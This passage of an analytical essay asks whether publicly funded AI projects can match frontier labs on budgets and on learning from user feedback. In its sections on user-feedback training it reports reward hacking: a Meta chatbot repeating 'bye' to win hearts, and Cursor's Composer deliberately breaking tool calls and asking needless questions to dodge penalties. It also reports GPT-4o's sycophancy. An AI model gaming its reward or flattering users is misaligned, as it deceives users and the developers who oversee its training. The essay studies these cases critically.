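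The programme has found money elsewhere. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help. Together, these are less than Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter. Kovac reports that the $5 billion comes from existing agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, while the government expects its total research funding to fall. Some reports accused Darío Gil, the mission's director, of diverting research money to it. Gil disputes this in Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

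Genesis has launched 297 research projects, and its first supercomputer came online in under a year. When the department offered $293 million in research funding in March, it received more than 5,000 applications within six weeks. But Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding", and called Congress the highest priority. The chief executive of a commercial lab with that much demand would instead raise prices or sell shares.

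### Two plans for larger sums

CFG proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years for a European "CERN for AI", far more than Genesis has. About €25 billion of it would go to data centres. The budget design is very sensible because the EU, national governments and private partners would commit most of the money upfront, so the project could order chips and hire people without waiting for a yearly vote.

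However, the sum is now much smaller relative to Anthropic's compute spending than when CFG first proposed it in 2024. It was then more than twenty times what Anthropic had spent on compute the year before. Spread over three years, the upper figure is just under €12 billion a year, or about $13 billion at $1.15 to the euro, which is a third of Anthropic's present compute spending. The formula gives about minus 0.8, meaning that Anthropic passed this level nine or ten months earlier. The true date was probably a little later, because Anthropic's growth in 2026 has been faster than fourfold.

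CFG expects the project to need more money after its first budget runs out. AI chips last about four years on average, so the project would have to replace most of its hardware soon after that. To add to public funds, the project would let companies pay for particular research programmes, license its closed models to trusted firms, and rent out spare computing capacity.

Licensing models and renting out computers would help a little. If firms pay the project a tenth of their sales to license a model, they have to sell €10 billion worth to bring in €1 billion. Renting out computers pays well when chips are scarce, but then the project needs them itself, and CFG suggests renting them out only when the project has more than it can use. Licensing could eventually bring in much more, but only if the models are good enough that firms prefer them to what the labs already sell. A ban on commercial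 activity would rule out both.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies all pay into one partnership. Governments would probably borrow their part, and Belfield thinks lenders might prefer debt shared among several countries to one country making a single enormous bet. The partnership would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, since customers would already have ordered the current one.

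The project would begin with a pilot, and its partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. This is prudent because nobody has to promise hundreds of billions of dollars to an untested organisation, but it is slow by the labs' standards. If the labs grow fourfold a year and the partners decide every two years, each cluster has to cost sixteen times as much as the last one to keep pace, or four times as much if the labs only double each year. Each decision also gives several legislatures a chance to cancel the project, as Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993.

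Belfield's better answer is that the companies would join the partnership instead of competing with it, bringing their own capital and expertise and profiting from the results. This makes the formula much less relevant, since the companies' spending would count towards the project instead of against it. But the answer works only if somebody can sell the models, so it is an argument against barring commercial use.

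Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors at an initial cost Belfield puts at $400 billion. The F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending, but governments kept paying for it. One advantage it had over the Texas collider was that several allied governments wanted the aircraft.

In a comment on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's article, one of the five co-authors of the CERN for AI proposal says they have "definitely moved away from" its main ambition, publicly funded competition with the frontier labs. They still think Europe should build more computing capacity. The comment gives only one author's view and doesn't explain the change, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the budget and revenue figures.

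Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a group of middle-sized powers to fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. They doubt that such a group could reach the frontier, because Meta and xAI struggle to keep up even with almost unlimited resources. They argue that a model slightly behind would be affordable and would stop the leading labs from charging whatever they like or cutting off countries' access.

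The CERN for AI co-author is also sceptical that a public project could stay one or two steps behind the frontier, because Chinese open models seem to be falling further behind. A project with flat funding falls another year behind in spending every year, because its budget only matches what a lab spent at a fixed date in the past. Following is cheaper than leading, since later developers can copy methods that others paid to discover. But to stay one or two steps behind, a project still needs a growing budget, unless those methods get cheaper as fast as the frontier gets more expensive.

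### Emergency money

The best counterargument is that governments can outspend any company when they decide to. In March 2020, Congress passed its main COVID-19 relief law, which cost about $2.2 trillion, more than twice OpenAI's entire $856 billion compute plan.

Governments don't need to make a profit. This is a limited advantage at the moment, because OpenAI isn't making one and investors are still funding it. It would matter more if investors wanted their money back, because a private lab would then have to cut its research and a government would not.

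Belfield thinks governments probably would not treat AI as an emergency. States borrowed enormous sums for the two world wars, and somewhat less for the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, but American governments have repeatedly refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. Belfield expects AI to look more like clean energy, a long-term problem in which companies are already willing to invest. A serious AI disaster, or a rival country's sudden lead, could quickly make governments more willing to borrow.

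Apollo is the most encouraging precedent, because it was peacetime research and Congress funded it quickly. After President Kennedy proposed the moon landing in 1961, Congress roughly doubled NASA's budget two years in a row. At its peak in 1966, Apollo cost about 0.4% of US GDP. The same share today would be nearly $130 billion a year, more than three times what Anthropic spends on compute.

But NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first moon landing, and NASA later cancelled the last few landings. Apollo could survive this because it had a fixed goal and most of the expensive development was over by then. By the table's figures, an Apollo-sized AI budget would stay above Anthropic's revenue for ten months at the company's current growth rate, or about three years if growth slowed to 50% a year. A government that wanted a few years' lead to work on safety might think that worth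 the price, but one that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to persuade its legislature to fund another Apollo-sized project each time the lead ran out.

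## What a model learns from its users

An Apollo-sized budget would buy a public project chips and staff, but no users. Users give a developer four different things:

- **A training signal:** evidence about which responses were good, which the developer can use to adjust the model.
- **Knowledge of what people want:** which tasks they bring and how they describe them.
- **Discovery of failures and misuse** that the developer's own tests missed.
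- **Practice in running a service:** making it fast, choosing when it should stay quiet, and withdrawing a bad version quickly.

A developer gets a training signal and deployment experience from its users. It gains the experience by operating a model for outsiders, whether or not it trains on their data.

Using a model doesn't normally change it, so a developer that wants to learn from users has to build a system that turns their behaviour into training data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) says the dominant way of improving models is still offline, relying on human annotations and on simulated tasks whose results a computer can check.

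### From a heart emoji to a new model

In such a system, the developer usually records some reaction from users and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict it. The developer then trains the main model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, and tests the result on a random group of users. The developer needs a reward model because training involves scoring huge numbers of responses that no user has seen.

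Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took Meta's chatbot through all four steps and published most of the details.

People using the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love reaction". To choose which reaction to use, the researchers first checked whether hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. Hearts had the strongest positive link, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

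Meta's researchers built the reward model by training a small version of Llama on a million examples, including 100,000 responses that had received a heart. The model estimates the probability that a given response in a given conversation would get a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million messages. Project U from the earlier thought experiment, with its 500 million requests a day, would handle that many in five hours. Project N's 1,000 testers would need nearly three years, although N could simply pay them to rate every response.

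The reward model predicted users' behaviour surprisingly well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts, on their responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts measured in live tests, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ten versions is a small sample, and the model predicts only hearts. Still, a developer with such a model can estimate how users will react to a new version before they see it.

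The researchers then trained a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. In the score, separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each run took 256 chips for a day or two, which would cost less than $40,000 at $3 per chip-hour. That is cheap by the standards of a frontier lab, and having the users is harder than paying for the computing.

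Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts.

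The 28% rise is well supported, but the 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and that calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user may send dozens. In a much smaller test, with 100,000 prompts per version, even the 28% rise would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A project with few users would struggle to measure effects of this size.

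The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing its task better. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

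The responses changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The loss of helpfulness is a little harder to interpret, because the score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements, and the paper itself argues that annotators don't represent users. Some of the 16% could reflect disagreement between the two groups, but probably not all of it, since few users are likely to have wanted a chatbot that kept saying goodbye.

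### Cursor's five-hour loop

Users can rate a response with a heart, but programmers also show what they think of it by keeping the code or undoing it. This is implicit feedback, which the model's developer infers from behaviour rather than from a rating. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses it to train a coding model called Composer.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses feedback from users to improve its model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests that nothing important got worse and releases the new version. Cursor keeps the full cycle to about five hours because feedback is most useful for training the version that received it. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so the company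 needs large batches to see progress.

In live tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report margins of error or how many cycles it took to produce them. The number of cycles matters because a 2% gain every five hours would be much more impressive than a 2% gain over several months.

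Composer gamed its reward in two ways:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid, so a broken call could never earn a penalty. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It therefore began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

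Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when real people are trying to get work done, because in a simulated task cheating just raises its score. This is partly true, but users alone didn't correct the unnecessary questions. Cursor's staff had to notice the falling edit rate and work out what was wrong with the reward.

### Learning from corrections

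Cursor first used this method on Tab, its autocomplete feature, which suggests code as the programmer types. The company calls the result "highly effective" but gives no figures. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a different method, used on a similar product at the Chinese company Tencent.

Their system doesn't need a reward model. When the assistant suggests code, the system records the text immediately before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on to another part of the work, the system treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as what the assistant should have suggested. Another AI model trims this text to a sensible length and filters out bad examples, and the developers train the assistant to produce the remaining text directly.

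At Tencent, the share of AI code suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. A tool can raise its acceptance rate just by withholding weak suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports live tests in which a filter for weak suggestions raised acceptance but lowered the share of code that the tool completed. At Tencent, the share of code that the AI wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions does not fully explain the gain. Other changes may account for some of it, because the comparison is between earlier and later months rather than between random groups.

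These results are encouraging for a public project because they didn't require a mass market. About 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the product each day, making an average of 273 requests each. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Acceptance also rose among users outside the company, from 25.0% to 37.6%. Most large governments employ more than 10,000 people who write code or documents, although their work may be less varied than the public's.

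This is also much closer to a gain in capability than Meta's hearts were, because the assistant got better at predicting code that a professional would keep. But Dong and colleagues started from a small model with 6.7 billion parameters. A frontier model makes fewer mistakes for its users to correct, and those that remain are probably harder to learn from.

### Do ordinary conversations teach anything?

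In a chat, most feedback comes as another message, in which the user asks for a shorter version, say, or points out a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a developer can train on such messages and got mixed results.

One study used two public collections of conversations to find thousands of responses that users had complained about. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of replacements, one using the users' complaints and the other using only the original requests. They then trained two small models on each set. If the complaints contained useful information, the models trained on the first set should have done better.

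The models did better in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions. They did worse in all four on WildBench, which has longer, more complex questions, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it worse at following clear instructions.

They also tried the simpler approach of encouraging responses that users had praised and discouraging those they had complained about. This lowered one model's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. Praise was a poor guide, partly because some users praise a model for complying with a harmful request, hoping that it will go further.

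Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is good but has been measured badly. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked two models to improve the original responses, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

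They then took the cases in which only the version informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, and had a strong AI model judge which version was better. The judge chose the fixed response only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It tended to favor better style, and was less accurate on problems that models couldn't fix unaided. Liu and colleagues' tests also relied on automated judges, so this weakness could explain why complaints seemed to help so little.

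I would trust the general finding more than the exact percentages.

An AI judge also decided which problems counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same experiment on 2,000 responses in which they had planted errors, agreement was 0.81. Complaints still raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%, but the judge picked the right response only 55% of the time for the larger model.

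A more serious limitation is that this experiment improved individual responses and didn't train a model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models, with a method that needs neither a judge nor a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the response it had already given:

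score = log(probability after seeing the user's message / probability before seeing it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it should have said only yes or no. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES". Those words get negative scores, and training makes them less likely next time.

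Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. The largest improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Both tests use fixed rules or an answer key, so the blind spot of automated judges can't explain the gains. One of the smaller models got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports that training on real conversations improved instruction-following and results on reasoning benchmarks. On this evidence, conversations mostly teach a model to do what people ask.

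Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest that if models can't recognise these improvements, user feedback contains information that a developer can't obtain through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If so, a public project without users couldn't make up for the missing feedback by copying a commercial model. This is still speculation, and none of these studies tested it.

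### When feedback made ChatGPT worse

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in post-training, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so rewarding their approval can reward agreement. The company called this an early assessment, and changes to ChatGPT's memory and use of fresh data may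 also have contributed, so the episode doesn't show that ratings alone caused the problem.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and relied on the users' response, a decision the company described as "the wrong call."

The live test failed because it had much the same flaw as the training. If a developer rewards a model for pleasing users and then checks whether users are pleased, the check will not reveal that they are pleased by the wrong things. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's user forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Cursor's measure, whether an edit stays in the code, is somewhat safer because it depends partly on whether the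 edit works.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a public project without such ratings would lose less than their volume suggests, and would avoid one way of making its model worse.

### Where the capability comes from

Cursor has about as much direct access to its users as any developer, but it credits most of its recent progress in capability to other things. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the new model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, an AI model deletes a feature from a real program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program passes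 its original tests. This method doesn't require anyone to use the product. Cursor treats the model's communication style and the effort it spends on a request as separate matters of behaviour.

The developers of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, made a similar choice. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that an AI model graded the responses during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries out responses and is trained to favour those with higher rewards. The team tested finished versions with live users to check them and choose between them.

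A training signal from users seems to improve a model's tone most easily, then its ability to follow instructions, with smaller and less certain effects on knowledge and reasoning. The main exception is Tencent's autocomplete, which worked because programmers left behind corrected code that the model could copy.

The public evidence may understate what frontier labs learn from their users. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers lack conversation logs from newer models, and their own logs came largely from models released in 2023. A lab with millions of recent conversations about difficult professional work might learn much more from them, and it would have little reason to publish its method.

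### Knowing which tasks matter

Users can also improve a model's capability indirectly, by showing the developer what to train it for. Cursor found that a model's scores on public coding tests were often only loosely related to how useful it was. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares those tests with CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from real coding sessions. A typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two widely used public tests. But its description is typically 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests.

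Programmers ask for much more than the public tests require, with much less explanation. A developer who trained for those tests would get a model that is good at small, carefully specified repairs. Cursor chose its training tasks to reflect the most common ways people use its product.

CursorBench doesn't depend on customers, however, because the sessions came from Cursor's own engineers. Any AI project employs programmers and could build something similar. The project would find it harder to build a benchmark for the work of nurses, accountants or shopkeepers, and harder still for uses it hadn't thought of. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A panel of paid testers would probably have missed this change.

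Much of what people want is also specific to them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A developer can use that complaint to fit the model to that user, but training the model on it for everyone would make the model worse for most others. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default personality could suit them all.

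A public project can do without most of this knowledge if it mainly builds models for scientists or civil servants, but not if it wants to offer the public a general assistant.

### Failures and misuse

The conversations in which users praised a model for complying with harmful requests were a bad source of training rewards, but a safety team can learn from them how people try to get past a model's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. A developer can add the successful attempts to its tests and strengthen its defences without training the model to please those users.

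Wide use also reveals failures quickly. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. The test results had looked good, and the people best placed to spot the problem had raised only a vague concern.

But a large number of users can't replace a few attentive people. Copilot's model sometimes wrote the correct code but inserted it a line or more away from where it belonged. Staff discovered this while testing the product themselves, after automated tests and live experiments had failed to catch it. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed something before the release that the live test missed.

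A public project could therefore find many faults through careful internal testing, especially frequent ones. It would be worse at finding rare faults, as the comparison between Project U and Project N suggested, and misuse that its testers wouldn't think to attempt. User feedback helps with safety and reliability more than raw capability, although fixing a frequent failure makes a model more capable in practice.

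### Running the service

A good model can still work poorly in a product. The Copilot team wanted one model to replace the two it was using to suggest code. In the first live experiment with the final version, suggestions appeared 11% faster, but users dismissed 12% more of them and kept 13% less suggested code.

The team then changed how and when the editor showed suggestions. Dismissals were about 10% lower than under the old system, although this result was no longer statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of things it had measured. The clearest gain came from a small change that stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. This reduced dismissals by 22.4% with the same model, and users accepted about as many suggestions as before.

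This would have been very difficult to learn by asking people. When the team surveyed users in an internal trial of the new model, 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference in quality. Most of the live experiments ran for at least a week, with users assigned at random, and even then many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

Experience also helps when something goes wrong. After OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem, it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. A new organisation with the same software might take much longer to decide who could order the change.

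None of this makes a model better at mathematics or science, and a project that never serves the public can manage without most of it. Going without it would be a bigger problem for MAGIC, the proposed multinational developer, which would have to learn to run a service after long isolation, when its models were already extremely capable and its mistakes could do the most damage.

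## Whether the advantage of having users reinforces itself

The third premise was that money and information from users reinforce each other, so a public project without them falls further behind every year. Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland describe this loop in Network Law Review and write that AI models appear, at least at first sight, to compete for the whole market. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls worries about control over data "unjustified and overstated". Both could be partly right, because the loop could exist but be too weak to matter much.

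### Advantages that look like a loop

A large lab has other advantages that are easy to mistake for this one. Through economies of scale, a lab with ten times the customers spends a tenth as much on training per customer, but this doesn't improve the model. A head start doesn't necessarily grow, since a lab that began three years early may stay only three years ahead.

An ordinary network effect makes a product, such as a phone network, more useful because other people are using it now. A chatbot works about as well for someone whose friends all use a different one. Use improves a chatbot only if the developer learns from that use and changes the model. *Contested Ground* (2025) lists network effects and data feedback separately among the causes of "tipping", in which one firm ends up with most of a market.

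The difference matters when users want to leave. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives the example of Craigslist, a classified ads site that still makes a lot of money with a very basic product. A seller who leaves by themselves finds no buyers elsewhere, so everyone would have to move together. Chatbot users can mostly leave one at a time, which is one reason to expect data to lock people in less than an ordinary network does. Hagiu and Wright also generally take this view in *Data-enabled learning*.

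### When a small lead runs away

Suppose that 1% more quality brings a developer a% more users, and 1% more users brings b% more quality. A developer with a 1% lead in quality gets a% more users, who add ab% to its quality. That brings more users, who add another (ab)²%, and so on. The original lead is therefore multiplied by

1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1/(1 − ab),

as long as ab is below 1. If ab is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the lead runs away.

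If a = 2 and b = 0.1, then ab is 0.2 and the loop is weak. A 10% lead grows by 2 points, then by 0.4, then by 0.08, and settles at 12.5%. If a = 4 and b = 0.3, then ab is 1.2 and the loop is strong. Each round adds more than the last, and a 1% lead reaches about 32% after ten rounds.

A loop therefore does not have to make a public project fall further behind every year. With the weak loop, the gap ends up a quarter larger than it would otherwise have been and then stops growing. The project would still be at a disadvantage, because its own a is close to zero if it is barred from commercial activity. If its researchers improved the model by 10%, the improvement would stay at 10%, while a commercial lab with the same idea would end up with a 12.5% improvement.

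The model oversimplifies by treating b as fixed. The millionth user probably teaches a developer less than the thousandth did, so even a strong loop should eventually slow down. The model also combines the information users provide and the compute their money buys into b. If b is 0.3, perhaps 0.05 comes from information and 0.25 from compute, and almost all the careful evidence is about the information.

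### How a firm with less data can win

Economists call the information part of the loop data-enabled learning. The best-known theory of it is in Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020). In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers in every period. A customer values a firm's product at s + f(N), where s is the product's value without any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served customers, and f(N) is the value added by what the firm has learned from them. Either firm can sell below cost to win customers and their data.

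The entrant wins if its product is better by enough to make up for the incumbent's advantage in data:

s_E − s_I ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)],

where the sum runs over all future periods j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the firms value a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the incumbent's lead in learning over the whole future, supposing that each firm had the customers from now on.

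The entrant can therefore start with no data and still win. Suppose the incumbent's data adds 10 to the value of its product, and more data would add nothing further. The entrant starts at 0 but has better methods, so its data would add 4 after one period, 8 after two, and 12 from the third onwards. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's weighted average is 9.76, and it loses unless its product is better by 0.24 in some other way. If δ is 0.95, the average is 10.84, and the entrant wins without any other advantage. It sells at a loss for the first few periods and makes the money back later.

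In theory, low borrowing costs should give governments a high discount factor δ, but yearly budget votes may make them act as if it were quite low. A project barred from commercial activity also couldn't recover the cost of a subsidy from customers later. But if the rule forbids only selling, the project could still give its model away, which is about as large a subsidy as an entrant can offer.

If both firms learn equally well, the theory is much less favorable to latecomers, because the firm that wins one period is further ahead in the next and so keeps winning. In the basic version of the theoretical model, the winner's customers don't benefit from its later progress, since the winner can charge them for its full value.

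Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users, which improves the product for everyone, from learning within one user, which improves it only for that person. A chatbot that remembers someone's job and preferences is harder for that person to leave, but those memories don't help it attract new users. About half of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted were specific to the user who made them, so acting on those would give a lab's existing users more reason to stay without improving the model for most others.

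In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright add several conditions for a lasting advantage. The data has to matter a lot compared with other ways of improving the product. It also has to stay useful, and rivals must be unable to buy a substitute or copy the resulting improvements. Large AI models only partly meet these conditions. Cursor hurries to use feedback within hours, which suggests that much of it goes stale, and rivals can copy some improvements through distillation.

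### Search engines and rare queries

Search engines provide the best measurements of this feedback loop, because every click is some evidence of which result was right. Google also holds about 90% of the world search market, so if user data can entrench a leader anywhere, it ought to do so in search.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries repeatedly with the same algorithm, using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past searches. Assessors then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

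For popular queries, the results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, the results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all of its data. (Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.) The study doesn't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with enough data, but it does show that a small search engine had too little data for rare queries.

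A larger rival seems to have much less to gain. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 queries that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how the results improved as more people searched for them. Each doubling of the number of searches added roughly the same amount to the share of users who clicked on the top result. By this estimate, access to Google's data would raise that share at Bing from 23.5% to 24.8%.

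Google has about eight times Bing's share of desktop search in the United States, so b is very roughly 0.03. At that value, 1% more quality would have to bring in more than 30% more users for each round of the loop to produce a larger gain than the last.

Allcott and colleagues estimated the other half of the loop with a field experiment on 2,354 internet users. They paid some Google users to try Bing, and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. When the researchers combined both halves, feedback from data increased the effect of other changes on market share by about 1%. In the simple model, ab is therefore about 0.01.

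They call this part speculative, and it rests on strong assumptions, including that new queries are a good guide to old ones. But the feedback stayed minor even when they assumed the largest response to quality that their data allowed.

The two studies can both be right. If each doubling of data helps by a similar amount, Bing needs only about three doublings to match Google, while Cliqz needed many more. Each extra user helps most when an organisation has hardly any, as a public project would at the start.

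If the loop is this weak, Google must keep its lead for other reasons. One is that Google is better, or at least that most people prefer it. Another is that many of its users have never tried the alternative. When Allcott and colleagues offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those chose to keep Bing afterwards. Others who had changed their default forgot to change it back. A good public assistant could likewise miss out on users because they had never tried it.

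In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The court gave scale more weight than Allcott and colleagues do. It found that user data improves search at every stage, and that Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. But the court also cited Google's internal experiments, which suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. This is evidence that quality has little effect on usage (a low a), and the advantage reinforces itself only if users improve quality and quality attracts users.

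In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users interact with its results. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Klein and colleagues think data sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, sharing click data did not change Google's 88.9% share of US desktop search.

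A small search engine can also benefit from the market leader's output without having the leader's data. Klein and colleagues report an experiment from *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) in which a Chinese search engine lost access to the leader's autocomplete suggestions, and clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%.

Search is an imperfect guide to AI models, and the error could go in either direction. A search engine needs clicks on a particular query or a similar one, whereas a language model can often apply what it learned from one request to a very different one. That should make b smaller. But a company that pays thousands of dollars a month for a coding model has much more reason to switch to a better one than someone looking up a restaurant, so a is probably much larger.

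### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX had enough compute to lease some of it to Anthropic and Google, but its models lagged behind theirs. Axios' *Scoop* reported in July 2026 that Grok 4.5, from SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, still trailed its competitors' best models. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. The same day, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*.

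SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days before Cursor announced that the deal had closed. In a footnote to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI disclosed that it had given the model extra training on anonymised data from people's work in Cursor, to improve it at coding and long tasks. The scores in the card show that the model improved. The table gives the scores of both Grok models at the same effort setting, and those of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same tests.

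| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (coding in Cursor) | 66.7% | 69.9% | below 70.8% | below 70.8% |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 15.7% | 26.0% | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (very long software tasks) | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| APEX-Agents (banking, consulting, law) | 47.1% | 57.5% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

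(With more effort, Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench, ahead of every other model tested.)

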